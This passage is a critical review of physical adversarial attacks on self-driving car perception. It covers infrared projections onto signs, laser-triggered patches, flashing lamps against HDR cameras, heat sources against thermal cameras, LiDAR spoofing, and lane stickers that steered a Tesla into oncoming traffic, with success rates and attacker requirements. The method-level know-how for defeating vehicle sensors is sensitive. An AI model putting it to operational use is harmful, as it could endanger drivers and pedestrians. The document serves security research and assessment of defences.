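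Nassi and colleagues had already tried to avoid this problem in 2020 by projecting phantom images too briefly for people to notice. At 20 frames a second, a phantom detected in every frame could enter Apollo's tracker in 0.2 seconds and stay there for another 0.3 seconds after the projector went dark. If the car braked for the phantom, a driver who was looking elsewhere would not know why.

### Near-infrared patterns

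Zimmer and colleagues made the projection invisible by using near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red. A filter in front of a camera's sensor can block this light, but car manufacturers often leave the filter out because it costs money, weakens the camera in poor light and makes lane markings harder to detect. They say that systems from Tesla, Mercedes and Mobileye remain sensitive to infrared, and they reported their findings to all three companies. They did not test any of these companies' recognition software.

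Their device works like a slide projector. A lamp shines through a transparent film, and small printed squares on the film keep the infrared light off parts of the sign. Those parts look normal to the camera, while the rest changes colour, mostly towards red. For each colour channel of a lit pixel, the model is

C' = C + ρ · R

where C is the channel's brightness in ordinary light, R is the brightness of the red channel, and ρ depends on the channel and on how strong the lamp is compared with the surrounding light. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 150. At dusk, with ρ = 0.6, the lamp raises it to 240, so a lit square differs from a blocked one by 90 levels. In brighter surroundings, with ρ = 0.1, the difference is only 15.

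The attacker can choose only which squares to block, and finds an arrangement by random search, which requires access to the classifier's output scores. In simulated near-darkness, causing any wrong label took an average of 123 queries across patterns with different numbers of squares. With the best combination of number and size, the average fell to 68 queries and the attack succeeded on 95.1% of the images. Causing a specific error can take more queries. Getting a stop sign classified as a chosen speed limit took 376 on average, probably because the two signs look so different. Getting one speed limit sign classified as the highest limit took only 28.

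An attacker who cannot see the target model's scores can compute the pattern on a surrogate model. When Zimmer and colleagues moved patterns between four sign classifiers, 56% to 77% still caused a wrong label, compared with more than 95% on the classifier used to compute them. Hiding attacks transferred between two detectors in about 93% of cases. The classifiers were all trained on the same German signs, however, and patterns might transfer less often to a manufacturer's model trained on different data.

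Daylight sets a clear limit. The next table gives success rates per image in simulation, for German signs.

| Light on the sign | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Any sign given any wrong label | Sign not detected by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 73.4% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 57.2% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
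| 4,000 lux | 15.1% | 67.9% | 91.9% |
| 5,000 lux | 1.3% | 28.6% | 56.3% |

The success rate for the stop sign changes little up to 2,000 lux and then falls sharply. The attack remained more effective on American signs, possibly because that classifier had fewer signs to tell apart; the success rate for the same kind of error fell from 98.5% to 25.8%. Full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so an attack with a lamp of this strength is limited to dusk, night, deep shade or indoor car parks. Hiding a sign works in brighter light than making it pass for a particular other sign.

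For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues computed ten patterns for each goal, at about four minutes per pattern. They placed the lamp two metres from the sign. Indoors, at about 1,000 lux, all ten patterns worked for every goal. In a parking lot at similar brightness, nine of ten made a speed limit read as the lowest one, eight of ten made one read as the highest, and all ten worked for each of the other goals. Moving the camera changed the results at some positions. At one indoor position with a steep viewing angle, only half of the patterns for raising the speed limit worked.

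The researchers then mounted a test camera at the rear-view mirror of a car and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. At 30 km/h, the models made the intended error in 84.4% to 98.0% of frames, depending on the attack's goal. These results partly address the old objection that physical patterns fail as a car approaches. However, the rates are for frames cropped to the sign and come from research models run on the recordings. The test didn't involve the car's own software, so it doesn't show whether a vehicle would have driven past a stop sign.

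The physical tests also stayed at around 1,000 lux, well below the brightness at which the simulated attack collapsed. Even at that level, the researchers used a stronger lamp than in their first trials, where the attack had worked only up to 300 lux. The equipment's price of under $50 is therefore a poor guide to what an attack in sunlight would cost. Headlights made no significant difference to the attack at 4 to 9 metres, because European rules limit how much light they may throw at the height of a sign.

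Zimmer and colleagues assume a car that relies on cameras alone. They argue that a map might not help, since a car that read "20" where its map listed 80 km/h would probably brake anyway. This is plausible for a false low limit, but the argument does not apply to a hidden stop sign, where the cautious response to a conflict is to follow the map and stop.

### Patches that a laser activates

An infrared lamp beside the road affects every susceptible camera that passes while it is on. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims for finer control by combining a printed roadside patch with a laser. The patch becomes adversarial only for a car whose camera the attacker hits with the laser.

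The laser exploits the way most car cameras record an image. A rolling shutter exposes the rows of the sensor one after another, not all at once. If a camera takes 27 milliseconds to work through 1,080 rows, it starts about 40 rows per millisecond, and a laser pulse of 2 milliseconds colours a band of at least 80 rows. Repeating the pulse in step with the camera holds the band at the same height in every frame. Liu and colleagues call this coloured stripe the trigger, and compute a patch that needs it. In simplified form, the loss is

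L = α · L_attack(patch with stripe) + β · L_benign(patch without stripe)

where α and β set the balance between the two goals. L_attack is low when the model makes the intended error, and L_benign is low when the model behaves normally. Further terms favour smooth, printable patterns that resemble ordinary pictures. The software improves the patch for a range of stripes, then looks for the stripe that works best with the new patch, and repeats both steps.

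Laser light scatters inside the lens, so a real stripe is not a clean band of colour. Earlier work imitated this scatter with random noise. Liu and colleagues measured it by subtracting the average of several frames without the laser from the average of several frames with it. In digital tests, a patch computed by an earlier method succeeded in 15.2% of cases on average. Optimizing the patch and the stripe together raised this to 41.8%, and adding the measured scatter raised it to 94.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from measuring the scatter, which an attacker can do only with a camera of the same model as the target's.

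The earlier method, TPatch (2023), used sound to disturb a camera's image stabilization. It needed a bulky loudspeaker within about 7 metres of the car and succeeded 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues report a 91.9% success rate at 50 metres, for hiding and appearing attacks combined, but both figures need some explanation.

The 50 metres is the distance between the laser and the car. The patch, a 60-centimetre square, was only 15 metres from the car when the recording began and 1 metre from it at the end. In a test with a parked car, an appearing attack had almost no effect once the patch was more than 12 metres away. A long laser beam therefore lets the attacker stand further back but doesn't make the car misread the patch any earlier.

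The 91.9% success rate is for the best run of 50 consecutive frames, out of about 300, with the car moving at 5 km/h. For hiding attacks, the length of the run hardly matters, since the rate over the best 150 frames is still 98%. For appearing attacks, the rate falls from 83% over the best 50 frames to 44% over the best 150. Fifty frames last 1.7 seconds, which is long enough for a tracker to accept a false stop sign, so the shorter run is a reasonable measure for an appearing attack. An attacker has to sustain the effect for longer to hide a sign, and the patch did well at hiding signs over both run lengths.

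Liu and colleagues also drove faster and counted all usable frames between 15 metres and 1 metre from the patch.

| Speed | Usable frames | Hiding | Appearing | Changing the label and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 150 | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 30 km/h | 50 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

They attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the camera. The hiding attack held up best, perhaps because a green stripe across a red stop sign removes some of the features the detector uses. In the digital tests too, a green stripe made stop signs easier to hide, while a red one made it easier to cause false detections of them.

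Most of these results are for cases where the attacker knew the detector. On detectors that had not been used to compute the patch, hiding attacks still worked in most frames, but appearing attacks often failed, and they failed completely in two of the six combinations. In the moving test without the laser, the models behaved normally 99.1% of the time, so the patch also met the goal of not affecting ordinary traffic.

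The test closest to a whole system used a small robot programmed to stop at stop signs. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time without knowledge of the robot's detector. Such a robot moves slowly and has no map or planned route to check its camera against. To attack a car in traffic, the attacker would also have to keep a visible laser on a moving lens a few millimetres wide, and anyone in the beam might notice it.

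### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Another attack interferes with how a camera combines several exposures into one picture, and needs no patch or stripe. A single exposure cannot capture both a dark road and bright headlights, so many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. They take a short exposure to preserve the bright areas and one or more longer ones to preserve the dark areas, then merge them. This works only if the light stays the same from one exposure to the next.

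Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break that condition with a flashing lamp. The extra light in exposure b is

Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt, taken over the time that exposure b lasts

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera and p(t) is 1 while the lamp is on and 0 while it is off. Suppose one exposure lasts 0.8 milliseconds and another 50. In steady light, the long one collects 62.5 times as much light as the short one, and the merging software can correct for that ratio. Now let the lamp flash for 5 milliseconds in every 25. The long exposure catches two flashes, or 10 milliseconds of lamplight. The short one catches either 0.8 milliseconds of it, which makes the ratio 12.5, or none at all. The software receives two incompatible accounts of how bright the scene is, and its attempt to reconcile them can produce a picture that is too dark, too bright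 or short of contrast.

The attacker doesn't need to know the merging method or synchronize the lamp exactly with the camera. Because any bright lamp disturbs a camera, Domeke and colleagues compared the regular flashes with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. They tested seven cameras in a dark room, two metres from the lamp.

The cameras reacted very differently to the flashes. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, although the typical frame was brighter. On a Wyze home-security camera, a third of the frames darkened that much. The flashes switched on the Wyze camera's automatic night lighting in all ten trials, while neither control did in any of its ten. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures, and one lost contrast in places.

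In a camera that was not merging exposures, the flashes made 27% of frames at least 50% darker than under steady light, though only 1% were at least 80% darker. Flashing light therefore disturbs ordinary cameras too, which complicates the claim that merging has a specific weakness. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the extreme failures of two devices whose internal processing the researchers could not observe.

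A test on driver assistance used a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, and the lamp three metres in front of the device's camera. The display showed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when an object was ahead, but it showed neither when the lamp was flashing. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of the frames. A pedestrian became brighter and stood out more from the background, but glare covered other parts of the picture.

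Domeke and colleagues do not claim that OpenPilot failed to detect anything, and their design would not support that claim. In this test they compared the flashing lamp only with a lamp that was off, not with a steady light, so ordinary glare could explain the missing path. The lamp's position, three metres ahead at camera height, also favoured the attack, and a bright light there would be obvious to any driver.

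In daylight, this attack has less effect than the infrared patterns. In simulation, the strongest lamp darkened the picture by 80% at night but changed it by only 3.5% in the daytime, and the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. With the real iPhone, raising the light in the room from 0 to 27 lux, which is dimmer than a normally lit living room, removed most of the effect. Cameras that capture bright and dark areas at the same moment should be immune, because they have no gap between exposures to exploit.

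### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras help automated vehicles see in the dark by recording the heat that people, animals and engines give off. They also work in fog and smoke. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) names Zoox and Nuro among the companies that have built them into automated vehicles. A thermal camera's raw signal needs much more correction than an ordinary camera's, and a heat source in view can cause errors in that correction. The paper describes three ways this happens.

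An added heat source can reduce the contrast between a pedestrian and the background in a thermal camera's image. The sensor distinguishes at least 16,000 levels of heat, but the detector usually receives an image with only 256 shades of grey. The camera limits how many shades it assigns to the most common temperatures and gives the rest to less common ones. In a scene with many different temperatures, none is common enough to reach the limit, so the camera spreads the shades evenly from coldest to hottest. If such a scene ranges from 0 to 40°C, a pedestrian's clothing at 30°C and a wall at 25°C differ by about 32 shades. Adding a heat source at 240°C stretches the same 256 shades over six times the range. The difference shrinks to about 5 shades, which makes the pedestrian harder to distinguish from the wall even though the temperatures of both are unchanged.

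Calibration creates another weakness. Individual points on the sensor drift as the camera warms up, so the software readjusts them every two to five minutes. If a heat source stays in view during this process, for instance while the car waits at a red light, the corrections can retain its outline, which then appears in later images after the source has gone. A source shaped like a person can make the detector report a pedestrian minutes after the attack ended, and an investigator who looked at the scene when the car braked would find nothing there.

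The third weakness is in the optics. Reflections inside a thermal camera can keep the shape of their source, whereas those inside an ordinary lens blur into a shapeless flare. The thermal camera can therefore record a ghost image of a hot object where there is none.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three thermal cameras with three detectors, using heat lamps that emit no visible light and can't be felt from more than about a metre away. The resulting loss of contrast reduced the detectors' average precision for pedestrians by up to 50%. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed real pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91%. These are maximum rates, not typical ones, but they were measured from a moving vehicle with a physical heat source, which makes them stronger evidence than much of the work on patches.

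The attacker needs to know how the target camera processes its images, information often found in manuals and data sheets, but doesn't need access to the detector or a computed pattern. Heat sources already on a street can trigger the same errors by accident. Few vehicles are at risk for now, because few cars have thermal cameras.

### False and missing LiDAR points

LiDAR supplies its own light and so works equally well in the dark, but its receiver can't always tell its own pulses from someone else's. It calculates distance from the time t between sending a pulse and receiving the echo:

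D = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. An echo from a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver after 100 nanoseconds, it corresponds to a point at 15 metres, where there is nothing. Many such pulses with the right timing can form a cluster that a detector takes for a car. To remove an object, the attacker floods the receiver with pulses that override the genuine echoes, and the points that belong to the object disappear or scatter. Some newer LiDARs give their pulses a recognizable signature, known as fingerprinting, and reject echoes that lack it.

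Aiming has long been the main obstacle to these attacks. Seen from the side of the road, a sensor 10 centimetres wide on a car at 50 km/h moves by its own width in about 7 milliseconds, so earlier demonstrations were done in controlled conditions and at walking pace. To find out how realistic the threat is on a road, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that detects the LiDAR on an approaching vehicle, follows it and keeps the attacking laser pointed at it automatically (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). They also designed a removal attack that can work against LiDARs with fingerprinting.

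The work of Sato and colleagues weakens the argument that nobody could hit a moving sensor. However, the attack requires a tracking system, an aiming system and a spoofing laser that work together within milliseconds. They ran the removal tests on a vehicle using the driving software Autoware, at night on a private road, with a licensed driver at the wheel. Because they kept to 5 km/h to avoid damage, the tests show that the attack can affect a complete driving system, but not what that system would do at the speed of normal traffic.

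Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, attacked LiDARs with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. The interference acts on the electronics inside the housing. The circuit that receives the echoes, the device's monitoring sensors and the beam-steering parts all picked it up, even though such devices undergo strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. A signature on the laser pulses gives no obvious protection against this attack, because the disturbance doesn't have to arrive as light.

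### Whether combining sensors helps

Using several kinds of sensor makes a car harder to deceive with some attacks. The benefit depends on how the car handles disagreement between sensors, because a rule that makes real objects harder to hide also makes false ones easier to create. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera half of the time and the LiDAR half of the time, independently. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, the attacker must fool both to hide an object, so the chance of success falls to 25%. But fooling either one is enough to create a false object, so that chance rises to 75%. If the car accepts only objects that both sensors report, the chance is 75% for hiding an object and 25% for creating a false one.

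Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, often using weights learned by a neural network. This approach may still be vulnerable when only one sensor is attacked. In their experiments on thermal cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested two models that combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one. A heat lamp that emits no visible light should leave the ordinary image unchanged, but average precision still fell by 45%, compared with 50% for thermal detectors alone. The ordinary camera offered little protection, presumably because the models had learned to rely on the thermal image where people are hard to see.

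Domeke and colleagues raise a similar concern about cameras and LiDAR. A manipulated camera image is still a valid image, so it triggers no fault indicator, and the system may keep giving it full weight. They have not tested this and say that a test would require a complete vehicle with several kinds of sensor.

Liu and colleagues expect sensor fusion to limit the damage from their laser-activated patch, for example by stopping the car before a collision, but they don't expect it to reveal that an attack has taken place. LiDAR and radar also can't correct a misread sign, whether the pattern on it is printed or projected.

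The map is the main safeguard for signs, but using it depends on sensors too. A car can look up a stop sign only if it knows its own position, which many systems find by matching LiDAR points to a stored scan of the surroundings. If the car misjudged its position by one junction, it would look for the sign in the wrong place. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacks the matching step. It scores how easily false points would upset the match at each place along a route, so that the attacker can choose the most vulnerable place, and it made a LiDAR-equipped robot misjudge its position on a long drive. The test used a robot, not a car, and a vehicle with satellite positioning and motion sensors would have other evidence of where it was.

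## What happens when a whole vehicle is attacked

A perception error changes how a car drives only if nothing later in the system corrects it. The tracker can keep following an object through a few missed frames, the car may keep a sign in memory after detecting it, a map or another sensor may contradict the camera, and the planner may reject an implausible path. In a driver-assistance system, the driver can also intervene. Each of these safeguards makes some attacks harder, but a few also make other attacks easier.

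### From single frames to a whole approach

Suppose a car takes 20 images while approaching a sign and accepts the sign if it detects it in at least one of them. Suppose also that an attack's success in one frame is independent of its success in the others. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames must hide the sign in all 20, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An appearing attack that works in only 10% of frames needs to succeed just once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

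This result depends on how many detections the car requires before it records a sign. Apollo requires four in a row, so the appearing attack succeeds in about 0.15% of approaches. The hiding attack leaves the detector a 10% chance per frame of finding the real sign, so the car fails to record it in more than 99.8% of approaches. Requiring several detections therefore protects the car against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide.

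Real frames are not independent, because two images taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. In the extreme case, the attack works in all 20 frames or in none, so the hiding attack succeeds in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%, the same as their per-frame rates. Success also changes with distance, so an average over frames cannot predict what happens during an approach.

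### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated car

None of the published stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues simulated in 2023 made the car cross the stop line. They tested five combinations of attack and detector in the driving simulator SVL, running each ten times at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. They deleted stop-sign detections at random, at the rates they had measured on a real road, and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers.

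The attacks failed because they were weak just before the car had to brake. One attack on the detector YOLO v3 had an average success rate of 53.1% over all distances. But between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking point for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames.

Wang and colleagues then changed how the software computes a patch. Earlier attacks practised on signs of all sizes equally, although a sign is small for most of an approach. The new method, SysAdv, chooses each size s_i in the image with the probability

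p(s_i) = (1/s_i²) / Σ (1/s_k²)

where the sum covers all the sizes in use. It also leaves out sizes that don't affect the outcome. These are signs so close that the car can no longer stop in time, and signs so distant that the detector would miss them anyway. A narrower range makes the search easier. In a separate simulation, a patch computed for signs between 30 and 100 pixels wide had an average success rate of 70.5%. One computed for signs of up to 416 pixels averaged 51.9% and almost never worked between 10 and 20 metres.

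The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line. RP2 is the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and FTE is an attack that Jia and colleagues published in 2022.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original patch | Patch computed with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
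| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result required an extra term in the loss that favours smooth patterns. On average, the new patches made the car cross the line in 72% of runs. The average success rate over all distances rose only from 55% to 74%, but within the critical range it rose from 31% to 69%. The original attacks therefore did not fail because of a general limit on what a patch can do. However, all the new patches were white-box attacks, and they were tested only on a simulated car.

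The failure of the original patches also depended on how hard the car brakes. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. From 35 miles per hour, this is about 20 metres at 6 m/s² (hard braking) and 36 metres at 3.4 m/s² (gentle braking). If the car brakes gently, it has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign is smaller and easier to hide. With gentle braking, the original FTE patch made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware.AI. With hard braking, it never did.

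Deleting detections at random also treats the frames within each distance range as independent. At a detection rate of 90.4%, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million, so the tracker almost never drops the sign. Real missed detections tend to cluster, so the simulation may underestimate how often an attack erases a sign the car has already recorded.

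In simulated attacks on pedestrian detection, a published T-shirt pattern led to a collision in an average of 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds, even without SysAdv. The improved pattern raised this to 82%. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it doesn't show how many of these collisions the patterns caused.

### Sign recognition in four production cars

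Several of the same researchers then tested cars sold to the public. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, as agreed with the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested. They call the cars C1 to C4.

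The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on attacks transferring from other models. They chose RP2, FTE and SIB, the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. Zhao and colleagues published SIB in 2019. None of the three had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the research models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB had a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 60.5% for the original. Wang and colleagues computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

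The researchers tested the cars on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and repeated every test three times. A driver started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign and drove past it at 5 miles per hour, the car park's maximum speed. The researchers counted a hiding attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign is before the car passes it. The three cars that recognize speed limits display a new limit only as they pass the sign, because that is where it begins to apply.

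All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The next table shows how many of the six combinations of attack and surrogate hid the sign, and whether the car still had an unaltered sign in memory 60 seconds after the sign disappeared.

| Car | Sign | Successful combinations | Sign remembered after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |
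| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | yes |

RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5 both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three trials. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Two patterns computed without any knowledge of the car worked against C2's stop-sign recognition, but no attack worked on the other four functions, so the 6.7% success rate doesn't describe any of the cars. How well an attack transferred between research models was also a poor guide to whether it would work on the cars. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had worked on one unnamed production car in its original study, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%, yet it hid the sign from C2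 every time.

Three trials leave much uncertainty about each combination. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues consider a different outcome unlikely, because the car had many chances to detect the sign each time it approached and the results never varied. More trials would have been difficult outdoors. Testing 14 signs three times each took over two hours per car, or about three minutes per pass. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 trials per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change.

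This is also one of the few published figures for how long outdoor testing takes. An attacker with a car of the right model could test a dozen finished patterns in an afternoon.

The slow speed probably made it harder to hide signs from the car. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so the camera had about six times as many chances to detect the sign. The tests may therefore underestimate how often hiding attacks would succeed in traffic. On the other hand, the researchers had just put the signs up on a roof, so no map could have listed them. On a public road, a car that also uses a map to locate signs might still respond to a hidden one.

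Wang and colleagues claim too much when they say that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The figure includes all sales of the five listed brands, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four of them. They also assume that every model of a brand has the same system.

The tests measured what the car displayed, not whether it braked. In a car with driver assistance, a driver who isn't shown the stop-sign symbol loses a reminder but can still see the sign. The same error would be more serious in a system that stops for signs on its own.

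### How memory changes the odds

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues found that C2, C3 and C4 store a sign's type and location and delete them only after passing that location. They call this spatial memorization. They showed an ordinary sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. The cars kept a stop sign on the display until they had passed the place, and displayed a speed limit when they reached it. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds.

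With such a memory, a hiding attack has to prevent every detection that would be long enough for the car to store the sign, while an appearing attack needs only one. Wang and colleagues express this in two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = Π f_i^(d / nvt)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − f_i)^(d / nvt)

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the unaltered sign, divided into n equal sections, and f_i is the share of frames in section i in which the attack works. The car travels at speed v and must detect a sign for at least time t to store it. It covers the distance vt in that time, so it has d/vt opportunities to store the sign. Π is the product of the terms for all n sections.

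For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that needs half a second to store a sign has four opportunities to do so over 30 metres. If an attack works in half of the frames throughout the approach, SysHA is 0.5⁴, or 6%, and SysAA is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If the attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, the average is still 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%. With equal rates per frame, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because an attack that succeeds at every opportunity also succeeds at least once.

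Wang and colleagues used SysHA to reassess the three hiding attacks on research models. They printed the patterns, measured them outdoors from 0 to 30 metres, and averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour and over values of t up to one second.

| Attack | Known model, average per frame | Known model, SysHA | Six other models, average per frame | Six other models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
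| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak over a single range of distances. RP2 worked in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres, where a car at these speeds could no longer stop at the line. SysHA counts this late detection as a failed attack because the car still ends up displaying the sign. It is therefore a better measure of attacks on the display than of attacks on braking. The SysAdv study ignored detections at such short distances when it assessed braking.

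Oddly, RP2 and FTE have higher average SysHA values on the six other models than on the model for which the researchers computed the attack patterns. This may be because a pattern that happens to work at almost every distance on one of the six models can raise the average even if the attack fails on most of the others.

SIB also has an appearing version. On the known model, its hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack when measured by frames. The new measures reverse the order, with 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. On the six other models, the values are 12.4% and 64.2%. Memory also makes some refinements to appearing attacks unnecessary. Combining one pattern for long distances with another for short ones raised the per-frame average by 22 percentage points, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

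The differences between the cars must come mainly from how well the patterns transferred to each car's detector, because the memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. None of the six patterns hid the stop sign from C1, which had no such memory. The only car that missed a sign was C2, which had it. The two patterns that hid the sign from C2 had to keep the car from storing it during an approach of more than 20 seconds. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor, and their tests don't measure how much it contributed.

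The formulas also assume that an attack's chance of success at each opportunity equals the share of frames in which it works. Whether this holds depends on how the car stores a sign. If the car must detect a sign in every frame for half a second to store it, a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would almost always succeed, as with Apollo's four-frame rule. SysHA would give a success rate of 66% in the example with four opportunities. The experiment showed that one second is long enough to store a sign, but it did not show how many detections the car needs within that second.

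If a car keeps the signs it detects in memory, an attacker may not need to keep a false sign in view. A real sign shown for one second still affected three of the cars a minute later. A projected or displayed sign might do the same, and could be gone by the time the car reacted. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so this is a conjecture.

### Rules and controllers that overrule the model

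The attacks described so far targeted a detector, but Wong and colleagues attacked complete driving agents in the simulator CARLA. They found that ordinary control software sometimes corrected the errors that the patch caused in an agent's model. The three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, are publicly available and use camera images but no LiDAR. Wong and colleagues didn't change the agents' code, so all the software around the model could still intervene.

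Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. The researchers also tested TCP with a patch of random noise and a patch computed without adjusting for the light in the simulator. Neither stopped the car, so the effect was not simply a reaction to an unfamiliar object. All three repetitions gave the same result.

Patches designed to change the car's direction failed at first. They were meant to steer the car left into the oncoming lane on a straight road, and to make it go straight at a right turn. TCP's model planned the wrong direction in both places, but the steering command stayed close to normal. TCP and NEAT compare the direction of the planned path with the direction of the next point on the route, which they locate by satellite positioning (GPS). If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the route instead of following the planned path.

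When Wong and colleagues switched these rules off in TCP, the same patches made the car leave its lane. In NEAT, the car still made the turn without the rules. The researchers think the reason is NEAT's PID controller, which converts the planned path into steering. A PID controller combines the current error with the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, so a wrong plan that lasts only briefly may have little effect on the steering.

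The researchers also imitated an attack with complete control over the model's direction by setting the planned direction to a constant left turn, without using a patch. With the rules active, the car still stayed in its lane, so a stronger patch would not have helped. According to their analysis of the routes, these rules alone make a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

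The rules don't protect against attacks that stop the car, because a stationary car is still on its route. They may not prevent every change of direction either. JackZebra, which adjusts the patch on a screen as the victim responds, led TCP to wrong destinations in the same simulator. A rule that relies on satellite positioning also needs an accurate position, which Wong and colleagues assume the attacker cannot manipulate.

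Two features of the experiment helped the attacker. The researchers knew the models' weights, and they turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch because daylight bleached its colours, which would not be possible with a real print.

Tests on newer end-to-end planners showed a similar difference between direction and speed. On one recorded drive, the patch by Bouzidi and colleagues raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, but neither planner left the road or drove the wrong way. One of them, DiffusionDrive, also planned paths with a dangerously short time to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%. The collision rates equal one and two cases in six, so the drive may have contained very few scenes. The planners also had a high collision rate without the patch, so these results are weak evidence about cars in service.

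### Lane stickers and Tesla's Autopilot

Stickers on the road once changed a real car's direction of travel. In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The team had tested a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1, and tried both to erase a lane and to create a false one.

Patches around a real lane line made the line disappear from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked was so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed it. Tencent Keen Security Lab concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that the company had trained it on many examples of broken or partly covered lines.

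Creating a false lane was much easier. The team put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection and had the car cross it in Autosteer, Autopilot's steering mode. The car interpreted the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming one. Its ability to recognize worn markings may have contributed, since a system that accepts faint markings is also more likely to accept false ones.

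The stickers were simple, but finding where to put them by trying out markings by hand was laborious and prone to error. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a follow-up study presented in 2021 by Jing, Tang and colleagues, automated the search. The researchers described the markings with eight numbers, such as their size and position, and gave each candidate a score that rose when the false lane was more visible to the car and fell when the markings were more visible to people. The most efficient of the five search methods they compared was particle swarm optimization, in which many candidates move through the range of possible values, each drawn towards the best result it has found and the best that any of them has found. The resulting markings again led a Tesla in Autosteer into the oncoming lane at a crossroads.

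To compute the score, Jing and colleagues needed the camera images and lane results from inside the car. Tesla does not make these available to users, so the researchers obtained them by analysing the car's software. An attacker could do this on their own car and then put stickers in front of someone else's, without hacking into the target car. They would still need considerable expertise and a car with the same software.

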